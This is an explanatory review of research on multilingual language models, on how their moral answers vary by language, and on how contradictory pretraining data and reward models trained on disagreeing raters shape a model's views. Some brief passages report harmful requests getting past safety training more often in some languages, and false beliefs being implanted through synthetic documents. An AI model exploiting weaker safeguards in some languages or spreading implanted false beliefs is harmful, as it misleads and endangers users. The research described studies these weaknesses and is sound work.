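In small models, languages interfered with each other. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) compared models trained on Wikipedia text in English and one other language with models trained on the other language alone. The single-language models did better in Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi and Telugu. At identifying names of people, places and organisations, they averaged 86.9 out of 100 across all six languages tested, against 84.7 for the bilingual models. Swahili, which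 had the least text, did better alongside English, which seems to protect against the overfitting that happens with so little text. French also did better alongside English (83.2 against 81.7) when the researchers cut the French text to 100,000 sentences.

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov found that early in training, the gradients of Arabic and English conflicted, as did those of French and English, while the gradients of two batches of English text agreed. They took the conflict as a likely cause of the interference between languages. But all their models seem to have trained for the same number of steps, so the bilingual models trained less on each language, and that alone could explain part of the gap between them and the monolingual models.

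Giving each language its own copy of some layers raised the average score to 86.5, recovering most of the lost performance, but it made transfer between languages much worse. Ordinary bilingual models that learned the name-finding task in English scored 57.4 on it in the other language, while models with separate layers scored 13.8. Shared weights cause interference, but they also let a model use in one language what it learned in another. If the same is true of norms, a value that developers teach in English will tend to spread to languages whose speakers don't hold it.

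In *Gradient Vaccine*, Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) measured gradients in a translation model with 375 million weights and 25 languages besides English. They used 3,000 sentences with the same meaning in every language, so differences in subject matter could not affect the comparison. Languages from the same family had similar gradients. They also trained English-to-French translation together with one other language pair, and the French translations were better when the two pairs' gradients were more similar.

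A smaller test with four languages shows which gained and which lost. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Translation from English | Trained separately | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| French | 41.80 | 37.24 |
| Czech | 24.76 | 20.22 |
| Hindi | 5.77 | 13.69 |
| Turkish | 9.77 | 18.77 |

Training the languages together improved results for those with little data but worsened them for those with plenty. PCGrad could do little about this because it changes gradients only when their cosine similarity is negative, and many language pairs had positive similarity. The Gradient Vaccine method instead keeps a running average of each pair's similarity and uses it as a target. If French and Spanish gradients are less alike than usual, it adds some of one to the other until their similarity returns to that average. This raised the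 French score to 38.76, closing a third of the gap with separate training. Later results from Xin and colleagues on tuning the mix of languages suggest that a gain of this size could be achieved without a special method.

### The curse of multilinguality

The curse of multilinguality is the loss of performance from adding languages to a model of fixed size. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Conneau and colleagues (2020) and attributes the loss to languages competing for the model's weights, which eventually hurts the languages with the most data.

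The curse turns out to be mild. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights, using text in more than 400 languages. They fitted the loss in each language with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens per language. The middle term is the cost of limited capacity, and the last is the cost of limited data. They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the capacity term by about 8% and lowers the data term by about 3%, because languages teach each other something.

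To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the total training text, which is 32% less text per language. Training it takes about 3.8 times the computation. Training four separate models would take only slightly more computation, four times the original amount, but would also require four times the weights.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found no significant curse of multilinguality. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 40 billion tokens of English and another 60 billion spread over 25 to 400 languages. English loss was 2.678 with 25 languages and with 400. It rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707, when they gave rare languages more than their natural share, which they attribute to limited model capacity and the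 noisy text available in those languages. These results are compatible with those of Longpre and colleagues, who put far more weight on rare languages by dividing the text evenly, and who also found that the penalty shrank as models grew.

Theory also gives a reason to expect a small penalty. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) defines what it means to represent languages well and proves that the space a model needs to do so grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Real models still fell short of this theoretical result, by amounts that depended on data and computation.

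### Whether moral answers change with the language

Early tests borrowed from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) generated 6,500 such dilemmas and found that five models' answers varied across ten languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) put 460 dilemmas to 19 models in each of 107 languages and compared their answers with about 40 million human ones.

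Jin and colleagues described each model by six preferences, such as how often it saved the young over the old. The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7, apparently in percentage points, depending on the model. But the languages didn't group by culture. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model closest to human answers overall, English grouped with Finnish and Chinese, while Hungarian grouped with Kazakh and Uyghur. Some of the variation is probably due to sensitivity to wording. When they rephrased the dilemmas five ways within a language, two Llama models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions only 75.9% of the time.

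Newer models differ sharply in how much the language of a question affects their answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how to vote on 48 Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the questions and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50% for Mistral. Mistral answered "yes" to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh ones. It seems unlikely that Mistral learned to favor reform from the little text that exists in Romansh.

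### Whose views the answers match

Researchers need judgements from speakers of each language to tell whose norms a model follows, if anyone's. Its answers could be identical in every language because it applies one community's norms everywhere, or they could vary without matching any community's norms.

*Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) collected judgements on moral dilemmas separately in six languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, then tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion weights, against the majority view in each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain these differences, because people judged the dilemmas in their own language. Hindi speakers may have agreed less among themselves, though,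 which would limit any model's score. On another test, where Chinese annotators supplied the right answers, the models did best in Russian and slightly better in English than in Chinese.

The models' reasons varied less than their verdicts. In explanations by Qwen-3.5-27B, the best of the 13 models, weighing consequences was the most common style of argument in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were most common. Farid and colleagues also searched another model's training data for phrases from its answers, and found that the matching documents were mostly in the same language as the answer. This is weaker evidence of local influence than it sounds, because a Chinese phrase will rarely match text in any other language.

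Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built dilemmas around twelve values that China promotes, such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. If Chinese text had taught the models Chinese norms, they should support these values most when questioned in Chinese. Mistral-7B instead scored 63.55 in Chinese and 88.06 in English. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, also scored lower in Chinese (89.02) than in English, Japanese or Russian. The test is crude, because the alternative to each value was usually selfish or short-sighted, and people anywhere might reject it. But the results do suggest that the languages share one representation of these values. Xu and colleagues computed the average difference in a network's internal activity between Chinese texts that upheld a value and Chinese texts that violated it. Adding this difference while the model worked in the other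 languages made it favour the value in those languages too.

Surveys of broader attitudes give similar results. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 21 models leaned towards secular values and self-expression in all five languages, except that some were more traditional in Hindi. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) disputes the idea that models impose English norms everywhere, because their answers to a standard morality questionnaire differed significantly between languages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) replies that these differences don't bring a model's values closer to those of the people who speak the language. The reply is the stronger argument, because answers can differ significantly between languages without moving towards the speakers' values.

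A model whose answers match local opinion poorly may still know the local norms. It could learn from pretraining what people in Egypt think and still not answer that way when prompted in Arabic.

### Three explanations for a difference

A model may judge the same act differently in two languages for several reasons, which lead to different predictions. It may have learned different norms from the two bodies of text, it may understand or write one language badly, or its developers may have done their post-training mostly in one of the languages.

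| Test | Learned local norms | Weaker competence | Uneven post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with speakers' own judgements | Each language fits its own speakers best | The weaker language fits nobody well | Answers fit the norms taught in post-training, where it took hold |
| Explain the task more clearly | The gap stays | The gap shrinks | The gap mostly stays |
| Test the model before and after post-training | The gap is there before | The gap is there before | The gap appears or changes afterwards |

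Models' uneven competence across languages accounts for at least some of the differences. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge the values in a text, and GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 26 percentage points between languages. When a detailed marking guide replaced definitions alone, the range for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16.3 points to 10.6. Better instructions should not narrow the range if it comes from learned norms. Jin and colleagues found that models were no further from human answers in languages with few speakers, which seems to count against this explanation. But the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Hindi, for example, has hundreds of millions of speakers but relatively little training text.

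*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) is the most direct test of learned norms. Where officials are corrupt and taxes disappear, people may judge bribery or tax evasion less harshly, and models may learn this from their writing. Powdthavee asked six frontier models about such acts in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. When the questions named the misconduct, the models' answers differed across languages no more than on questions about friends and fairness. When the questions only implied it, the answers differed more (by 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect). But the differences were not significantly larger between languages from countries with very different institutions (the correlation was only 0.16). A link with institutions emerged after Powdthavee left out Chinese, a choice made after seeing the results. The differences were also small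 in absolute terms, with a standard deviation across languages of at most 0.35 on a five-point scale for any question.

Other experiments mix languages within a single question, which helps locate the source of an effect. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used 847 dilemmas from an English-language forum and 1,048 from a Chinese test. Nine models read and reasoned about each dilemma in all four combinations of English and Chinese. Changing the language of the dilemma shifted verdicts by 3.5 percentage points, while changing the language of the reasoning shifted them by 7.2. Trouble with reading Chinese is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, the instruction to reason in Chinese also gave the model the role of a native Chinese speaker, which may have contributed to the shift. Using Chinese did not bring the models closer to Chinese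 opinion. They already condemned fewer people than the human judges did, and most became even more lenient in Chinese.

Language can also affect a model that writes out no reasoning. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) studied JEV, a model that only returns a probability for each answer, and had it answer a values survey as various Saudis and Americans. Its answers for the two nationalities differed less in Arabic than in English, mainly because of the language of the questions. The language of the character descriptions mattered less, so JEV had not simply misunderstood who it was supposed to be. The result could mean that Arabic questions pull the American characters' answers towards Saudi norms, or just that JEV handles Arabic questions less well.

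There is better evidence that language acts as a source cue for everyday culture. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) reports that a prompt in Spanish can draw answers based on Spanish customs even when the model has information that the user comes from somewhere else. Customs appear in ordinary text more often than explicit moral verdicts, which may be why models learn to sort customs by language but not moral verdicts.

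Post-training is the hardest explanation to rule out because most of these studies tested only finished models. It can create differences between languages or hide them. Powdthavee suspects that words such as "bribe" trigger the same trained response in every language, which would hide differences learned in pretraining, but did not test models without post-training. Safety training is less effective in some languages than in others. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), harmful requests succeeded much more often in some of 59 languages than in others. Further training in many languages removed most of this difference, even for languages not included in that training.

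*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested one model before and after fine-tuning, which the other studies did not do. The model had already received training meant to make it compassionate. Fine-tuning on general helpful answers then cut its score on a test of compassion by 23.8 points in English and 15.7 points in other languages. The drop in Portuguese was 43 points. Fine-tuning on programming examples raised the score about as much in English as in other languages. Post-training can therefore change a model's values in many languages, but by different amounts, so a gap between two languages in a finished model may have been wider, narrower or absent before post-training.

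## Models trained on contradictory answers to the same question

A model can use the language of a question to infer who is likely to have written the answer, but often there is no such clue. Two web pages may give different solutions to the same equation in the same style, and the model trains on both. Log loss then rewards the model for giving some probability to each, as in the meat example without a cue. Yet language models often favour correct answers even though the web contains many wrong ones, so training itself may favour the truth. If it does, it might also favour one of two conflicting moralities.

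Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for a preference for correct answers in mathematics. The preference was small, and it disappeared in nearly every test where the wrong answers followed a consistent rule. Other researchers added marks that distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and models learned to favour the reliable ones. In these experiments, a source counts as reliable mostly because it agrees with the rest of the data.

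### Measuring a preference for correct answers

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solution contained a random slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on each version.

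The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one, which is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model cannot predict which of them the data contain. If it copies the overall frequencies, it gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, even though the model assigns the same total probability to correct and wrong answers.

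Krestnikov's measure adds up all the wrong answers that the program could have generated:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong answer)

In the example, the share is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. A model that memorised the one wrong answer in the data would assign 50% to that answer and 0% to the other nine, and it would also score 50%. A model that copies frequencies therefore scores exactly 50%, however it divides the remaining 50% among the wrong answers.

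A score above 50% indicates a preference for correct answers, but a score below 50% is harder to interpret, because the model may simply be bad at mathematics. On a similar set of arithmetic problems, models with 3.5 million weights scored only 64.1% after training on data with no errors. They gave a third of the probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the training data.

### Random errors and consistent errors

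| Weights | Share for correct answers against random errors | Against one consistent false rule | Against the false rule, with solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest models showed a preference for correct answers over random errors. The preference would have looked much stronger on the usual test, where the correct solution beat the wrong one in 87.4% of pairs. On a second set of problems, each of which appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4% for the largest models, and the preference was already present at 12 million weights. The preference also held when there were four random errors for every correct solution. The largest models scored 36.1%, while copying frequencies would score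 20%.

Models showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. The scores were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. The result was similar for ordinary prose. When Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and other names in the same way in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, models favoured the true version of new paragraphs in 46–49% of pairs.

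When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, the models' preference depended on how common those solutions were. In the second set of problems, models with 3.5 million weights gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would favour the false solution in every pair, even at 60%, so the 72% result reflects the imprecision of a very small model.

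The rule about consistent errors had one exception. When the false rule added a fixed number to the first product in an arithmetic problem and left the later steps correct, the share for the correct answer was 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

### When the model can predict which error will appear

Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, on data in which about half the solutions were wrong. The versions of the data differed in how the program chose each wrong answer. In the "learnable selector" version, it used the last digit of a number in the problem to choose which of ten fixed numbers to add to a product.

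The selector determines which wrong answer appears but is unrelated to whether the solution is wrong, so it is not a source cue. In the meat example, this is like knowing exactly what a B author would write without knowing whether the author is from A or B.

With this selector, the correct answer's share was 43.1–44.7%, compared with 54.5–56.8% when the program chose errors at random. A selector that used two or three digits was harder to learn, and the correct answer's share was just under 50%. The models never learned the formula used by another selector, and the share stayed above 50%, as it did with random errors.

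Even when the models could learn the false system, they gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the wrong answer picked by the selector, so the result does not show that they came to prefer the false system. The averages imply that models with 474 million weights gave roughly 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the selected wrong answer and 33% to other wrong answers. A model that had mastered both the arithmetic and the selector would give almost no probability to those other wrong answers. The models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic, and the two versions of the data also used different problems. The test does support the conclusion that correct answers lose their advantage when the errors are predictable.

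### The claims Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the paper attributed the preference for truth to compression. Minimising log loss is equivalent to finding a short code for the training data, and a system with a few rules takes less space than a long list of unrelated errors. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more probability the model should give to the true answers instead.

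Two experiments were designed to show this, but neither did. In the first, the program picked at random among several false rules for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The model had only divided its probability among more wrong answers. In the second, Krestnikov used a single false rule with a table of constants and lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the data, but fell to 51.3% against all possible wrong answers.

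Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models favour the truth more strongly as the false system gets more complicated. Two other claims also failed. One was that models favour the truth over consistent errors less than half the time, and the other was that models of every size favour it over random errors. Compression may still explain why models favour the truth over random errors where they do, but these experiments do not establish that.

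### Writers who tend to be right

In Krestnikov's data, nothing indicates which solutions are correct. Real text often contains hints, because a writer who is careful about one subject is often careful about others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn a truthful persona, a character that represents a group of reliable writers. In their account, the model infers from context whether such a writer is likely to be speaking and continues the text accordingly.

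Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on answers to questions about common misconceptions, then tested it on 164 other questions. Training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers instead cut it to 10%. The training questions had no factual connection to the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general than the answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data did not make the model more truthful.

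The training may partly have taught the model to say "no", which is often the right answer to these questions. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on equations written by named agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version of the data, two agents nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and a third nearly always used the false ones. When a new agent had been right about three operators, the model trained on this data predicted that the agent would be right about the fourth. In the other version, none of the three original agents was reliable about all four operators. The model trained on that data predicted false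 answers from the most truthful new agent, because the original agent most similar to the new one was wrong about the fourth operator.

The researchers also used simple classifiers to recover both answers from the internal activity of the model that had learned a truthful persona. Accuracy was at least 92% for the true answer and at least 79% for the false one, whichever agent was supposed to be writing. The model seems to compute both answers and then select one, so training it to give one answer does not necessarily erase the other.

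In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) gave a simpler reason for a model to learn such a distinction. If false statements tend to appear together, spotting one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is an imperfect measure of falsehood, since an accurate article can report that something did not happen. A small model trained on artificial facts first memorised them, and later learned to separate true statements from false ones. "True" in this experiment meant only the most frequent answer, so a model could learn the same distinction even if the most frequent answer were wrong.

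### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also learn to take more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave famous people random code names and wrote statements linking each code name to a person. Every statement carried one of two meaningless tags. The experiment had two stages:

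1. The model trained on the statements along with questions and answers about the code-named people. Statements with one tag always fitted the answers, and statements with the other tag never did.
2. The model trained on statements about new code names, again with both tags but with no questions or answers.

Afterwards, the model was better at answering questions about the new people whose statements carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. When the tags were right 95% of the time, a false statement with the trusted tag influenced the model's answers more than a true statement with the distrusted one.

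During training, the tag changed how much the model learned from each statement. The test questions carried no tag, unlike those in the meat example, where a cue in the question determines which verdict the model gives. Contradictory sources could therefore produce a single view, if the model learned to rely on one source and then gave that source's answer in every context.

Gradient alignment partly explains this effect. After the first stage, the gradient from a new statement with the trusted tag was more closely aligned with the gradients from questions about the same person, so learning the statement also improved the answers. The alignment was weaker for the distrusted tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not establish what caused this difference. The effect weakened with larger batches and effectively disappeared when each update used all the data, although the model also performed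 worse overall. Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be there. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the answers seen in training.

Natural features of text can act as tags too. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts, and five in another style gave a different set. The researchers measured how often the model gave each version the higher probability.

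| Preferred text | Rival text | How often the model favoured the preferred text's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper style | Novel style | 63.9% |
| Newspaper style | Social media style | 60.7% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

The model still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching the style of the question. Within one family of models, the larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

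Li and colleagues traced these preferences to agreement with other texts. They invented two groups of newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group's facts more often. The model came to favour that group even on new people for whom there was no supporting evidence. The same method could undo preferences learned in pretraining. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when both had equal support, and reversed when novels had nine times as much.

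The apparent source of a claim hardly mattered in a later experiment. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents that asserted a false fact, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model accepted the claims equally whether the documents credited them to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Repeating the claim clearly and keeping the documents consistent mattered much more. This is compatible with the earlier results, because all the documents made the same claim and the model had no evidence that any institution was unreliable.

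Models can also weigh sources named in a prompt, without further training, but they do it poorly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert found in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could reverse the preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently trusted the more reliable of two contradictory sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards a hinted answer to a multiple-choice question even when the prompt described the hint's source as always wrong.

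### From facts to norms

None of these experiments trained a model on rival moral views, and Krestnikov leaves open what happens when real systems of knowledge compete. Some of the findings should still carry over, because they depend on patterns in the text rather than its truth. A developed moral tradition is more like a consistent rule than a set of random errors. If a catechism and a utilitarian's blog each follow principles that make their positions on new questions predictable, there is no evident reason why minimizing log loss would make a model drop either one. How often the model gives each answer should then depend on how common that answer is and on any cues to the source.

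The preference for truth over random errors carries over less well to ethics. In mathematics, the model can compute correct answers using rules that also work on other problems, while random errors follow no reusable rule. Ethics may have no true system that is simpler than its rivals, and even if it does, people who reject that system don't make random mistakes. The closest moral parallel to a random error is a verdict that follows no pattern, and models might give such verdicts less weight than their frequency warrants.

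Making a false rule more complicated did not increase the correct answer's share, so these results give no reason to expect a model to settle on the simplest morality in its data, perhaps a single principle instead of a long list of duties and exceptions. The idea that it would is close to the claim that Krestnikov withdrew.

Facts also constrain one another in a way that moral verdicts often do not. A wrong date for a battle will contradict other documents about the people who fought in it. Krestnikov found some sign that such connections matter. When the data included checks that linked a false rule to other kinds of problem, the correct solution won 60–71% of pairs, up from about half, although Krestnikov did not measure its share. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that implanted beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge about the world. A moral view that rests on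 a factual claim, such as that fish cannot feel pain, is open to this kind of pressure, but a disagreement about how much the pain matters is not.

Trust in sources has the same limitation. A reliable encyclopedia helps a model predict many other texts because they all describe the same world, but a moral authority helps only to the extent that other writers share or discuss its views. A model that learns to trust whatever agrees with the rest of its data would therefore favour common norms, and perhaps norms expressed in formal prose, whether or not they are right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about widespread prejudices.

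The truthful-persona hypothesis also depends on reliable writers mostly agreeing. Careful moral writers often disagree, so a model could learn several moral characters from their texts without learning one that represents being right. These writers may be more like Joshi and colleagues' second set of agents, who were right about different things. A model trained on their texts would answer a new moral question by following the writer whose work the context most resembled.

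Testing these predictions requires a measure that does not treat one side's answers as errors. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) uses such a measure for religious claims. It gives invented informants identical track records and compares how much weight a model gives the record when an informant offers a natural or a spiritual cause for the same event. The task treats neither cause as true or false, so a model is not penalized for giving the record less weight for spiritual claims. A similar experiment could give two informants equally good records on facts and have them disagree about whether an act was wrong.

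## Reward models trained on raters who want different things

After pretraining, a model can give several incompatible answers to a moral question, each about as often as it appears in the training text. Much of post-training relies on raters who compare two answers and pick the better one, and they disagree too. A reward model trained on their choices usually gives each answer a single score. The highest-scoring answer can be the majority's favourite or a compromise, depending on how the raters rank all the answers they see.

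### From choices to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

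Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)). r is an answer's score, and σ is the function from the meat example that turns any number into a probability. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. The reward model learns its scores by minimising log loss on the raters' choices. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same formula to the language model's own probabilities.

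The reward model receives the prompt and the answers, but no information about who chose between them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which includes the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and passing moods or mistakes. Raters with different norms are therefore like data sources that the model has no cue to tell apart.

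### The learned ranking follows Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, the sum of an answer's win rates against each of the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly across all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the answer with more actual wins ends up with the higher score. The gradient on an answer's score is its predicted win rate minus its actual win rate, summed over all its rivals, so training stops when the two totals match. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so at that point it also means more actual wins.

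Suppose raters compare three answers about eating meat: permitted (P), permitted on certain conditions (C) and forbidden (F). The table adds up the win rates for two populations of raters.

| Answer | 70% rank P>C>F, 30% rank F>C>P | 40% rank P>C>F, 35% rank F>C>P, 25% rank C>P>F |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.40 + 0.65 = 1.05 |
| C | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.60 + 0.65 = 1.25 |
| F | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 |

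In the first population, the majority wins outright. In the second, the compromise wins, although only a quarter of the raters rank it first.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring compromises over polarising answers, but the first population shows a limit to this. With three answers, the scores always average 1.0, and C can't score more than 1.0 if nobody ranks it first. A compromise that is everyone's second choice therefore never wins outright.

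A majority's favourite can also lose. If 60% of raters rank P>C>F and 40% rank C>F>P, the scores are 1.2 for P, 1.4 for C and 0.4 for F. C wins even though 60% of raters rank P first. This result depends on including F, although every rater ranks F below C. If the raters compared only P and C, P would win by 60 to 40.

Near-copies of an answer can also change the result. If the raters saw four paraphrases of P alongside C and F, and split evenly between the paraphrases, each paraphrase would score 2.7 and C would score 2.6. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often write the same answer in many slightly different forms. The winner depends partly on which answers the model produced for the raters.

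### From scores to behaviour

The scores fitted to the first population are about 0.58 for P, 0 for C and −0.58 for F. They predict that P beats C 64% of the time and F 76% of the time, although both true rates are 70%. No set of scores on a single scale can match all three win rates.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the differences. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With equal starting probabilities and β = 10, the model trained on the first population would answer P 99.7% of the time, and the model trained on the second would answer C 94% of the time. RLHF can therefore turn a 70/30 disagreement into one consistent answer, whereas training on text with log loss preserves it as a mixture.

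Because the scores lie on one scale, they always fit a single ranking, even if the raters' majorities don't. Their coherence is therefore no evidence that the raters share an ordering. In Condorcet's voting paradox, three equal groups of raters rank three policies so that most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. All three policies have the same Borda score, so the reward model predicts an even split on each pair, although the actual split is two to one.

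One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not score answers. It looks for a model whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival model. For the three groups above, this model would choose each policy a third of the time. Where one answer beats every other by majority vote, the model would always give that answer. If 60% of raters rank P>C>F and 40% rank C>F>P, it would choose P, while the Borda count would choose C.

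Even small choices in data preparation can change which voting rule a reward model follows. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training the reward model. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training losses that correspond to other voting rules. Developers therefore choose how a reward model settles disagreement, whether or not they realize it.

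### How much each rater cares

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but seriously harms the few who need the money.

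Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer worth one point less to 80% of users and 20 points more to the other 20%. Mentioning it raises expected utility, the answer's average worth across users, by 3.2 points. But the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons. A model trained with squared error on numerical ratings would learn the average.

No method can reliably recover an answer's average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters prefer answer A and half prefer answer B. B is better on average if its supporters gain 3 points from it and the others lose 1, but worse if its supporters gain 1 and the others lose 3. The raters make the same choices in both cases. The learned ranking does match average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but the Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the grant matters far more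 to some users than to others.

Ignoring intensity has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But under Borda count, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the second population in the table, suppose three-quarters of P's supporters falsely rank F above C. The scores become 1.05 for P, 0.95 for C and 1.00 for F, and P wins. If all of P's supporters do this, F wins, which is the result they like least.

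Asking each rater for slightly more information would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater can be enough, under certain conditions, to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. The time a rater takes to choose also partly indicates how strongly they feel.

### Why real reward models depart from the theorem

A real reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so changing the score of one answer changes others. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can score B above A even when every rater prefers A to B, which violates a basic property of voting rules. This happens when the weights that best fit the other comparisons give B the higher score.

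Disagreement among raters also uses up capacity. *PrefMoE* (2026) compares reward models for simulated robots, keeping the number of comparisons fixed while varying the number of raters from 10 to 100. As the number of raters grew, a design that passed all the data through one shared component did markedly worse, while one that could send different comparisons to different components stayed about level. With 10 raters, who mostly agreed, the two designs performed almost equally well.

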